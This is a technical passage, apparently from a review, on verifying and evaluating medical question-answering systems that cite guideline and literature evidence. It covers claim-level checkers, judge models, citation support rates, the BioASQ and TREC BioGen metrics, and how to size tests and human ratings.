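A checker can compare a claim with the snippet it cites, with all the snippets the model received, or with passages from a new search. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) uses cancer guidelines to answer questions, splits each answer into claims (a median of seven), and runs a new search that retrieves seven passages for each claim. This caught more false claims, with fewer false alarms, than checking against the passages used for the original answer.

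However, if the checker runs a new search of the guidelines, a claim passes when any passage supports it, even if the model never saw that passage and cited a different one. To test faithfulness instead, the checker should compare the claim with the cited snippet first, then with the other snippets the model was given. If one of the others supports the claim, the claim is faithful and only the citation needs correcting.

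Details about the patient need separate handling because a guideline can't confirm that a particular patient is 71. Vladika and colleagues add the user's question to the evidence so the checker can confirm such details. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* labels every claim about the patient "unverifiable" and lets it through. That avoids false alarms, but if the model changed the patient's age from 71 to 51, the checker would not flag the error.

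### Trained judges and prompted judges

The judge is usually either an entailment model or a general language model. An entailment model is a fairly small network trained on labeled pairs of texts. It reads a claim and its evidence together and gives a probability for each label. A general language model is instructed to make the same judgment. Under the cardiology system's instruction, which is typical, the model must use only the passages provided and answer "supported" if one clearly supports the claim, "refuted" if one clearly contradicts it, and "unverifiable" otherwise. The model also names the most relevant passage and gives a one-sentence reason, which an entailment model can't normally do.

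Košprdić and colleagues compared the two kinds on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that experts had labelled against paper abstracts. They trained an entailment model called DeBERTa on most of the collection and tested it on 122 pairs left out of training. They gave the GPT-4 models an instruction but no examples. The F1 scores are averages across the three labels.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Contradictions recognised |
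|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 89% | 0.88 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 0.81 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 0.79 | 81% |

GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-4 Turbo overall. The trained model scored highest, but its lead over GPT-4 was about ten of the 122 pairs, and far stronger language models have since replaced all the GPT-4 models.

DeBERTa also had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. On HealthVer, a set of COVID-19 claims from search results, its accuracy was 50%. Adding more SciFact examples to its training raised this to 52%. Even then, it recognised 29% of supported claims and 27% of contradicted ones, because it labelled far too many claims "no evidence". According to the paper's abstract, DeBERTa beat GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the comparison in the paper's results uses SciFact.

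Two of DeBERTa's errors on SciFact show why contradictions are hard to detect. One claim was that cardiovascular events are the most common adverse events of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The abstract reported that gastrointestinal events were the most common, which contradicts the claim without explicitly denying it, and the model predicted "no evidence". Another claim was that the genetic changes in metastases closely resemble those in the original tumour. The abstract described the two evolving separately, but it shared so many words with the claim that the model predicted "support".

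Another weakness, specific to prompted judges, is that their strictness depends on the prompt. When Vladika and colleagues gave GPT-4o no examples, it caught 44% of false claims, and 95% of the claims it flagged were false. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of the claims it flagged were false. They chose the stricter four-example prompt because the later rewriting step can dismiss false alarms.

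Prompted judges also do not always agree with each other or with people. *MedRAGChecker* reports a kappa of only 0.13 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on a set of consumer health questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a pilot by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o gave four explanations an average faithfulness of 0.94, while two people gave them 0.85 and 0.65. Four examples are too few to show that the judge is lenient, and the judge in the earlier study of quotations from guidelines was stricter than its annotators. But the gap between the two people suggests that some verdicts have no agreed answer.

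The choice of judge often depends on cost. *MedRAGChecker* uses GPT-4.1 to label claims and trains three small models to imitate it. Together, the small models take about 0.3 seconds and cost about $0.0004 per claim, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. They chose the same label as GPT-4.1 for 87% of claims, but this figure hides weaker agreement on the other labels because most claims were "neutral", meaning the evidence did not address them. F1 was 0.95 for neutral claims, 0.53 for supported ones and 0.41 for contradicted ones. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore look at its results for each label and test it on claims from the system it will check.

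### How often citations support their claims

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which writes medical questions and uses such a judge to score whether the sources in a model's answer support its statements. Doctors' assessments supported its results. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the main finding, that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the models used retrieval.

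*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tests the citations in models' answers to 500 BioASQ questions. Four models answered from three or five PubMed abstracts, and a DeBERTa judge checked whether each cited source supported the sentence that cited it. Only 27% to 41% of these sentence-source pairs passed, and the rate fell when the models received more abstracts. Supplying the abstracts that BioASQ's experts had chosen improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations, so better search alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

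The true rates may be higher because the judge belongs to the same family as the one that missed most supported claims on HealthVer, though it is a different version and may have been trained differently. A sentence can also fail the check because of one extra detail.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) separates these partial failures from complete ones. It gave models unsolved biomedical research questions and examined 4,649 citations that led to real papers. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 produced nearly all of these citations.

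| Relation between the paper and the claim | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| The paper supports the claim | 37.4% |
| The paper partly supports the claim | 46.7% |
| The model cited the wrong paper | 15.9% |

Of these citations, 37% fully support their claims and 84% support them at least in part. The 37% is close to the range in *VERICITE*, but the 84% suggests that most citations point to relevant sources and that the claims often go beyond what those sources say. Unsolved questions may make this more common, since no paper fully answers them. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6% instead of 15.9%, so even this seemingly simple category depends on the judge.

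There was no detectable link between wrong citations and how well the rest of the answer was grounded. An answer that looks well supported can still contain a wrong citation, and a reader who checks a few citations learns little about the others.

### Adding a knowledge graph

*MedRAGChecker* supplements the judge's reading of the text with evidence from a medical knowledge graph. Its example is the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections", which is dangerous because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver, in these children. The retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, and the entailment model gave the claim a 93% probability of being supported. The knowledge graph gave it a plausibility of only 5%.

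To combine the two numbers, the system uses the logit, which turns a probability *x* into ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)). If *p* is the probability from the text and *s* is the plausibility from the graph, then

logit(combined score) = β × logit(*p*) + (1 − β) × logit(*s*)

where β is the weight of the text. In the aspirin example, the combined score is 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. These numbers imply a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph nearly three times the weight of the text:

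0.26 × 2.59 + 0.74 × (−2.94) ≈ −1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18

The full system applies this formula only when *p* is above 0.7 and *s* is below 0.3, meaning the text seems to support the claim but the graph strongly contradicts it. Otherwise it uses *p* alone. This "gate" prevents a vague graph signal from overriding a clear passage. The system used the formula for about 12% of the claims it could link to the graph.

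The paper tests two graphs. DRKG, built to find new uses for drugs, covers 63% of the entity pairs in the claims, while BioPortal, a hub of medical vocabularies, covers 94%. The table shows the hallucination rates that the small judges assigned to three models' answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | With DRKG, no gate | With BioPortal, no gate | With BioPortal and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
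| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

The paper attributes a difference of nine percentage points between the graphs to coverage. But only BioPortal has the gate in that comparison, and the averages given (34.2% and 25.2%) do not match the detailed results in the table. Without the gate, the two graphs have nearly the same average. The gate appears to matter more than coverage, although most of its benefit comes from one model. A lower rate also does not prove that the checker is better, since the answers are the same in every column.

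Human judgments are a more direct test, but the results are hard to interpret. On claims where adding the graph changed the verdict, people reportedly agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. If the two verdicts are opposites, each human label should match exactly one of them, so the figures should add up to 100%, not 133.2%. The breakdown by subject is more informative. When the graph changed a verdict about a drug's adverse events, the change was right 72% of the time, whereas it made the verdict worse on 23% of general claims about lifestyle.

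The aspirin claim was unfaithful regardless of what the graph showed, because passages that omit a danger do not entail safety. The graph therefore corrected the entailment model's mistake. But like the drug-safety rules in the previous section, a graph tests correctness, not faithfulness, so a system should report the graph's result separately.

### How many false claims a checker finds

Vladika and colleagues tested their whole procedure on four sets of questions, using GPT-4o for every step. Sensitivity is the share of false claims the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims it passes. Medically trained raters judged which claims were false and whether the final answer was better or worse than the first draft.

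| Questions | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 96% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's cancer team | 40 | 46% | 99% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 100% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the tuning questions, which the team used to refine its prompts, so the other rows are a better guide to performance on new questions. In those rows, the checker missed about half of the false claims. The abstract's 80% hallucination detection rate is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions and 25% on the real cases.

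The real cases improved most, perhaps because no guideline passage answered them directly and the first drafts left more to correct. This result is less secure than the one for the 60 test questions, because four physicians rated the test answers without knowing each other's verdicts, while only one scientist with medical training, working under supervision, rated the real cases.

As with the rules in the previous section, false alarms add up when false claims are rare, even at high specificity. Suppose a checker with 46% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads 1,000 claims, 20 of them false:

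false claims caught = 20 × 0.46 ≈ 9

false claims missed = 20 − 9 = 11

false alarms = 980 × 0.01 ≈ 10

About half of the 19 flags are wrong. If the system deletes every flagged claim, 981 remain, and 11 of them are false. The error rate falls from 2% to about 1.1%, which is a useful reduction, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining claims are true. In the real cancer cases, 85% of the flags were right, which suggests that false claims were much more common there, roughly one in ten.

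### A closer look at a checker's mistakes

In the cardiology study already mentioned, people examined the flags. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, so that errors would arise naturally. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared every claim with five guideline passages. Because GPT-5.4 had not read any snippets, the study measures agreement with the guidelines rather than faithfulness to snippets, but the checking works the same way.

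The team repeated the process three times with each of four search methods. It flagged 606 claims in the first drafts, counting repeats. The researchers examined them all, and a doctor confirmed the ones they considered hallucinations.

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
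| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Most of the true hallucinations were near misses. Wrong numbers made up 42% of the distinct errors, and misstated strength or logic made up another 24%. Only 10% attributed content to a part of the guideline that did not contain it.

The four search methods used the same first drafts, which isolates the effect of retrieval on checking. One method stored each table as a single passage. The other three stored each recommendation as its own passage, and two of these also restricted the search to the right guideline or the right section within it.

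| Passages searched | Claims flagged | Flags that were right | Distinct hallucinations found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Small | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small, right guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Small, right guideline and section | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

Using smaller passages alone revealed no more distinct errors. Restricting the search to the right section revealed five more, but the researchers already knew which section to use because they had written each question from it. A hospital's system would have to identify the section first. Better retrieval helped a little, but about half of the checker's flags were still wrong.

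Repeating the check helped more. A single run found only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Each run had its own first draft, so part of this gain may come from different drafts containing different errors. Vladika and colleagues also combined several verdicts on each claim, but found that sensitivity fell. The difference is probably due to how the verdicts were combined. Flagging a claim when any run flags it catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, while requiring the runs to agree reduces both.

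A second judge can reduce false alarms. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 also flagged 234 of the 284 hallucinations that the first judge had correctly flagged, but it repeated 113 of the first judge's 235 mistaken flags. If the system had flagged claims only when both judges did, 61% of its flags would have been correct instead of 47%, and it would have lost 18% of the correct ones.

The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong. Adjusting for how the team had chosen the 100 gives an error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is a small rate, but the checker accepted 14,274 claims, so it implies about 452 missed errors, more than the 284 it caught. On these numbers the checker's sensitivity was

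284 ÷ (284 + 452) ≈ 39%

although the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%. The estimate also changes the meaning of the study's best-known result, that only 1.7% of final answers still had a genuine error. That figure counts errors the checker was still flagging at the end. Errors it had accepted do not appear in it.

All five missed errors were small deviations from the guideline. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, for example, and another turned a weaker recommendation into the strongest class. The researchers estimate that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five. The rules from the previous section are therefore worth running alongside an entailment judge, because they are good at catching small differences that the judge misses.

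### Deleting, rewriting or abstaining

Rewriting a failed claim can preserve useful information, but the model can make another mistake in the process. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 received the failed claims with the checker's reasons and revised the answer up to three times. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 38 were fully corrected, 8 remained in a weaker form, and 13 had worse or mixed outcomes.

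The greater danger was rewriting claims that had been right. The checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. Of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 (35%) came from the corrections. The rewriting model had been told to fix problems that did not exist, and it sometimes changed a correct number as a result.

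Vladika and colleagues had better results. Rewriting improved 92% to 100% of the false claims their checker caught. In the real cancer cases, though, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged claims false, close to the cardiology study's 20%.

The procedure also uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer once. A simpler method, self-refine, has the model criticise and revise its whole answer. On a test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from self-refine and 1.1 from claim checking. Three Gemini models did about equally well with both methods, while the small Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.8 points from self-refine and 4.4 from claim checking. This suggests that strong models may not need claim checking to write better answers. But answers earn points for including what the guidelines recommend, so a method can raise the score by adding missing advice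 without removing any unsupported claims. Unlike a general revision, checking claims separately also leaves a record of which passage supports which statement.

When the snippets do not address a claim's subject, deleting the claim is safer than rewriting it, because the model has nothing to rewrite it from. The cardiology system revises only claims that a passage contradicts and accepts those it labels "unverifiable". In the worked example, it would correct the dose but leave "safe in kidney disease" in place. A system meant to produce faithful answers has to act on both contradicted and unverifiable claims.

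Deleting a sentence can also do harm if it qualified another one. Suppose an answer reports that drug X may have reduced stroke, then warns that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. If the checker wrongly rejects the warning, deleting it leaves an answer that is true but more dangerous. A person, or at least a second judge, should therefore review exclusions and warnings before the system removes them.

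For the other failures, the rewriting model should receive the snippet as well as the checker's reason, so that it can detect a mistaken reason. It should be allowed to leave the claim unchanged. As with the rule-based checks, the system then needs to recheck the whole answer, and it should stop after a fixed number of attempts. It should then remove any claim that still fails, and abstain if that was the claim that answered the question.

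In the worked answer, this procedure would correct the dose, restore the missing qualifiers to the claim about stroke and delete the claim about kidney disease. If the user had asked about kidney disease, the system would also have to say that it could not answer that part.

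## Measuring a whole system

Even a good checker misses some errors, so developers have to test the whole system, from question to final answer, to find out how often its answers are wrong. They also need several scores, because a bad system can do well on any single one.

### A near-perfect score without any evidence

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares five ways of searching for passages, using 250 BioASQ questions. It also tests a version that received no passages. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, wrote all the answers and then scored them from 0 to 1 with the DeepEval tool.

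| Measure | Five versions with passages | No passages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.893–0.902 | 0.978 |
| Relevance of the answer to the question | 0.658–0.701 | 0.287 |
| Passages contain the information needed | 0.775–0.887 | 0 |

The version with no evidence got the highest faithfulness score. According to the paper, this is because DeepEval checks for claims that contradict the passages, and without passages there is nothing to contradict. Like the hallucination rates discussed earlier, this measure can miss unsupported additions, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that the passages support 90% of the claims.

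The stricter formula, entailed claims divided by all claims, gives 0 to an answer that makes claims without evidence. But an answer that only abstains may contain no claims, which makes its score 0 ÷ 0, or undefined. Counting such answers as perfect would reward a system for refusing too often, the problem seen earlier with GPT-5-mini.

Relevance scores can have the opposite fault. The prompt in this study told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents did not contain enough information. That is the right reply when there are no documents, but a judge may give it a low relevance score. The researchers attribute the relevance score of 0.287 to generic answers, but correct uses of this reply may also have contributed.

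Four measures together give a fairer picture.

| Measure | Main fault it detects | How a bad system can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Invented or altered claims | It makes only a few safe claims |
| Completeness | Missing information | It includes everything, relevant or not |
| Relevance | Evasive or off-topic answers | It answers from memory |
| Abstention rate | Guessing, or refusing too often | It abstains at the right times but answers other questions badly |

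Evaluators should report these scores separately instead of averaging them. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) judges separately whether the context answers the question and whether the answer is grounded in the context, but then combines the two verdicts into a coloured badge. Yellow means that the answer is grounded in related context that doesn't directly answer the question. Red can mean unrelated context, a hallucination or both, so developers have to check the separate verdicts to learn whether to fix the search or the model.

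### How BioASQ scores answers

BioASQ scores its short "exact" answers automatically. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025*, list the official measures:

- **Yes/no:** F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no", averaged. This average is called macro F1.
- **Factoid:** the mean of 1 ÷ the rank of the correct answer, so a correct answer in second place earns 0.5.
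- **List:** F1 for the items in the list.

Macro F1 exposes systems that always give the more common answer. In the first batch of Phase B in 2025, 12 of the 17 yes/no questions had the answer "yes". Five entries got the same scores as a system that answers "yes" every time, with 71% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.41.

A high score for exact answers does not show that a system used its evidence. *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) describes a 2025 entry that relied on a language model alone and got a perfect yes/no score in the first batch, then middling scores in the next two.

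The paragraph-length "ideal" answers are harder to score. BioASQ's automatic measure, ROUGE, counts wording that an answer shares with reference texts. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words:

recall = shared pairs ÷ pairs in the reference

precision = shared pairs ÷ pairs in the answer

F1 combines the two. A variant called ROUGE-SU4 also counts pairs with up to four words between them.

Suppose the reference is "Drug X may have reduced stroke compared with warfarin", which has eight pairs. The table scores two possible answers.

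| Answer | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin may have reduced stroke compared with drug X. | 6 | 0.75 |
| People on drug X possibly had fewer strokes than people on warfarin. | 1 | 0.11 |

The first answer reverses the result, while the second reports it faithfully in other words.

BioASQ therefore has experts mark each ideal answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and these marks decide the official ranking.

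| Criterion | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|
| Readability | Clear, fluent writing |
| Recall | All the necessary information |
| Precision | No irrelevant information |
| Repetition | No repeated information |

None of the four measures whether the supplied snippets support the answer, so a developer who cares about faithfulness needs a separate check.

### When word overlap and experts disagree

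BioASQ's results pages carry a warning that good ROUGE results do not always imply good manual scores. As of 18 June 2026, the page for that year's competition, *Task 14b*, had no scores, so the figures here come from the 2025 page, *Task 13b*.

In the first batch of Phase B, the best scores for exact answers were 1.00 for yes/no questions, 0.58 for factoids and 0.55 for lists. For ideal answers, the entry with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 was not the one the experts rated highest.

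| Entry | ROUGE-2 F1 | Readability | Recall | Precision | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IISR 5th submit | 0.277 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 4.16 | 4.38 |
| UR-IW-1 | 0.229 | 4.47 | 4.58 | 4.18 | 4.44 |

The experts gave UR-IW-1 the highest marks in the batch for readability and recall. It also had the higher ROUGE-2 recall of the two (0.294 against 0.236), so the disagreement comes partly from F1 penalising wording that is not in the reference. The experts did not seem to mind the extra wording, since they gave UR-IW-1 a slightly higher mark for precision.

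Dueñas-Romero, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025), in *SINAI at BioASQ@CLEF 2025*, report a similar disagreement between ROUGE scores and expert ratings in the Synergy task. Version 1 of their system had the highest ROUGE scores, but the experts preferred version 3 on all four criteria, which the team credits to its improved prompt. Version 3 led version 1 by only 0.05 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale, with about 50 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

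A question's format can also hide abstentions. Their system's prompt for yes/no questions told the model to answer "no" if it could not infer an answer from the snippets. A "no" could therefore mean that the evidence was negative or that there was none, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The team's error analysis found that two of version 3's ten answers were wrong, and both were "yes". In one, the model concluded from loosely related snippets that the drug cinpanemab was effective for early Parkinson's disease.

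Even the answer key can be wrong. In the preliminary results that Nentidis and colleagues published for the second batch of Phase B, 21 entries had answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly. In the later table, each of those entries has one error and the organisers' weak baseline has gained a correct answer, so the experts apparently changed one answer in the key. With 17 questions, one answer changes accuracy by about six percentage points. Nentidis and colleagues report that the 2026 batches were about as small, with 11 to 21 yes/no questions, so a narrow lead in one batch means little.

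### Citations and contradictions in TREC BioGen

BioGen tests citations more directly. It is part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of competitions for search systems. The 2024 competition already required a source for each statement, and the 2025 one made finding contradictory evidence a main goal (*Negation is Not Semantic*, 2026). That year's competition had two tasks, for which 15 teams submitted 87 sets of results (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*).

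| Task | What the system receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| A: grounding | 194 sentences from answers to 40 questions | Up to three new papers that support each sentence and three that contradict it |
| B: attribution | 30 questions based on requests from the public | An answer of up to 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence |

Finding contradicting papers was the hardest part. In the automatic evaluation, the organisers' baseline had an F1 of 4.7%. One team, InfoLab, reached 15.7%, but several others stayed below 5%.

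Mottin, Mottaz and colleagues, in *SIB Text-Mining group at TREC BioGen 2025*, suggest that the problem lies largely in the search step. Search engines look for text similar to the claim, but contradicting evidence may use different terms. For example, a paper that attributes a disease to a virus can contradict the claim that diet causes it without mentioning diet. The team had a model write the opposite of each claim and searched for that too, but F1 was still only about 2%.

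In *Multi-System Biomedical QA with Post-Hoc Sentence Attribution for TREC BioGen*, Gurushankar Saisudha and Bergler added an entailment model to filter the papers before a language model judged them. F1 for contradictions was 4.6% with the filter and 4.8% without it. This difference is too small to show that the filter did harm, because F1 for supporting papers differed by 3.6 points between the same two systems even though the filter played no part in finding those papers.

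Some of the scores may be low because of how they were calculated. One of the example sentences defines cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis, and there may be no paper that contradicts this. The published formula for scoring systems against the experts' judgments gives a recall of 0 when the experts found no contradicting paper. Unless the organisers left such sentences out of the average, even an ideal system would lose points on them.

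The competition also shows how much the choice of judge affects whether a citation counts as support. For the system without the filter, the precision of the supporting citations was 67% when a language model judged them, 42% when human experts required full support, and 68% when the experts also accepted partial support. The experts covered only ten questions, so the comparison is rough, but the language model seems to have accepted many papers that supported only part of a sentence.

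In Task B, the best system depended on the measure. These are the automatic scores for three of Mottin and colleagues' systems.

| Measure | System b-1 | System b-3 | System b-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: facts in the answer that match the reference answer | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| Recall: facts in the reference answer that the system included | 36% | 34% | 31% |
| "Completeness": share of the answer that the judge considered required | 29% | 39% | 72% |
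| Citation coverage: sentences with at least one supporting citation | 48% | 98% | 78% |

The first system had the highest precision, but fewer than half of its sentences had a supporting citation. Precision was calculated by comparing each answer with a reference answer, not with the papers it cited, though Mottin and colleagues take the high precision to mean that the answers rarely contained unsupported content.

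The name "completeness" is also misleading. In the automatic evaluation, it measures how much of an answer is necessary, so a short answer that omits most of the important facts could score 100%. The system with the highest completeness score had the lowest recall. In the experts' evaluation, "completeness" has its usual meaning, the share of the important points that an answer covers. Comparing systems therefore requires reading the formula behind each score.

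Experts also count harmful sentences, and the organisers divide that count by the total number of sentences. An answer with one harmful sentence out of five scores 20%, but adding five harmless sentences would halve the score without making the answer safer. Counting the answers with at least one harmful sentence avoids this problem.

### Choosing the test questions

A hospital or company needs to test its own system on questions like those its users will ask, with the documents the system will search. It can't rely on a public competition to show that the system is safe.

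The test needs a mix of answerable questions, unanswerable ones, and ones with snippets about the wrong patients, as recommended earlier for testing instructions. Testers can make an answerable question unanswerable by removing every snippet that contains the answer. This produces a matched pair of questions with the same wording but different correct responses.

BioASQ's Synergy task is another source of realistic examples. In the first round of 2025, its experts judged the evidence sufficient to answer 43 of 74 questions. The other 31 were real questions from experts that the evidence found so far could not settle. However, BioASQ scored answers only to those 43, so its results don't show whether systems abstained on the rest.

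Testers should report abstention rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a system abstains on 90 of 100 unanswerable questions and 40 of 200 answerable ones. It answers 10% of the questions it should have declined and abstains on 20% of those it should have answered. Readers couldn't work out either error rate from the overall abstention rate of 130 out of 300.

Developers should not see the test questions before the test. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new questions for the next test. Vladika and colleagues' claim checker, for example, did much worse on new questions than on the ones used to tune it.

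### Rewording the questions

A system should draw the same conclusion from the same evidence however the user phrases the question. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote pairs of questions, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?", and supplied the same trial abstracts with both questions in each pair. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, did not change it or had an uncertain effect.

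A model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also asked the positive version twice. The table shows how often the two answers in each pair agreed.

| Questions | Same question twice | Positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% |
| Conversations of four messages | 78.4% | 70.7% |

Framing reduced agreement by about four percentage points overall and nearly eight in conversations, where the user kept pressing the same view. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no significant difference.

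The first column is at least as important, because nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even though the question and the evidence were identical. Some of this disagreement may come from the judge's inconsistency, but testers still can't attribute every difference between two answers to the wording. They also need to repeat the original question and compare the two rates of disagreement.

Evaluators also need to compare the conclusions of answers instead of their wording. When Yun and colleagues compared answers by vector similarity, the effect of framing almost disappeared, with differences of 0.01 to 0.03.

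Testers would need roughly 1,700 independent pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76.2% to 72.0%. A smaller test can still reveal large effects, and reading the pairs that disagree may expose a specific fault.

### Human raters and the harm an error could do

At least two people with medical training should check each answer against its snippets. They should work independently, without knowing which version of the system wrote the answer or what an automatic checker decided. A third person can settle disagreements, but the testers should calculate agreement first.

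Simple percentages make agreement look better than it is when errors are rare. On the 228 *CARE* sentences where two clinicians marked 12 and 6 errors, with 4 in common, they agreed about 218 sentences, or 95.6%. But since both accepted nearly everything, they would have agreed on 92.4% by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.956 − 0.924) ÷ (1 − 0.924) ≈ 0.42

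A kappa of 0.42 is modest, so the raters probably need clearer definitions before anyone relies on their error count. They could practise on a separate set of answers, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions before the real test.

The raters should also grade each error by the harm it could do. An error can reasonably be called serious if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is how Asgari and colleagues defined a major error. The grades below are for errors in the fictitious answer about drug X.

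| Error | Possible result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe in kidney disease" | Someone with severe kidney disease, whom the trial excluded, takes the drug | Serious |
| "Once daily" instead of "twice daily" | A patient takes half the dose used in the trial | Serious |
| "Prevents" instead of "may have reduced" | A doctor prescribes the drug on weak evidence | Serious |
| No mention of the 12-month span | A reader does not know how long the trial lasted | Minor |

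Testers can give serious errors more weight, but the choice of weight can determine which system looks safer. Suppose system A makes ten minor errors, and system B makes two minor errors and one serious one. If a serious error counts as five minor ones, A scores 10 and B scores 7, so B looks safer. If it counts as ten, B scores 12 and A looks safer. A weighted total is useful for tracking progress, but serious errors also need a separate limit.

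### How many answers to check

The earlier rule of thumb, that an error absent from *n* trials could still have a true rate of about 3 ÷ *n*, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent answers is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a system makes a serious error in 1% of its answers, the chance that a test of 300 answers finds none is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%, or about one in 20. Testers who find no serious errors in 300 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. A system that gives 10,000 answers a month could still make almost 100 serious errors in that time.

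If the test does find serious errors, the upper limit rises.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit after 300 answers | Answers needed for an upper limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Testers have to choose the number of answers in advance. If they keep adding answers until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without one, which is a lot of work for two raters.

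The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking each of 100 questions in three ways gives 300 answers, but if one wording produces an error, the others probably will too. In the worst case, the 300 answers count as only 100, and the upper limit is about 3%. Reworded questions should therefore form a separate part of the test.

The limit also applies only to the mix of questions tested. If 60 of the 300 questions were unanswerable and the system made no serious errors on them, its serious error rate on unanswerable questions could still be as high as about 5%. The test needs enough questions in each important group, such as those about doses or children, to calculate a separate limit for that group.

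Finally, the calculation assumes that the raters notice every serious error. If they notice 80%, the upper limit after 300 answers with no serious error found rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If an automatic checker replaces the raters and finds only half of the serious errors, as some checkers in the previous section did, the limit is about 2%.

The acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the system. A researcher who opens every cited paper can tolerate more errors than a nurse looking up a dose. The hospital or company should set its limits for serious errors and wrongly refused questions before it sees any results. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the document collection, because the old results apply only to the version tested.
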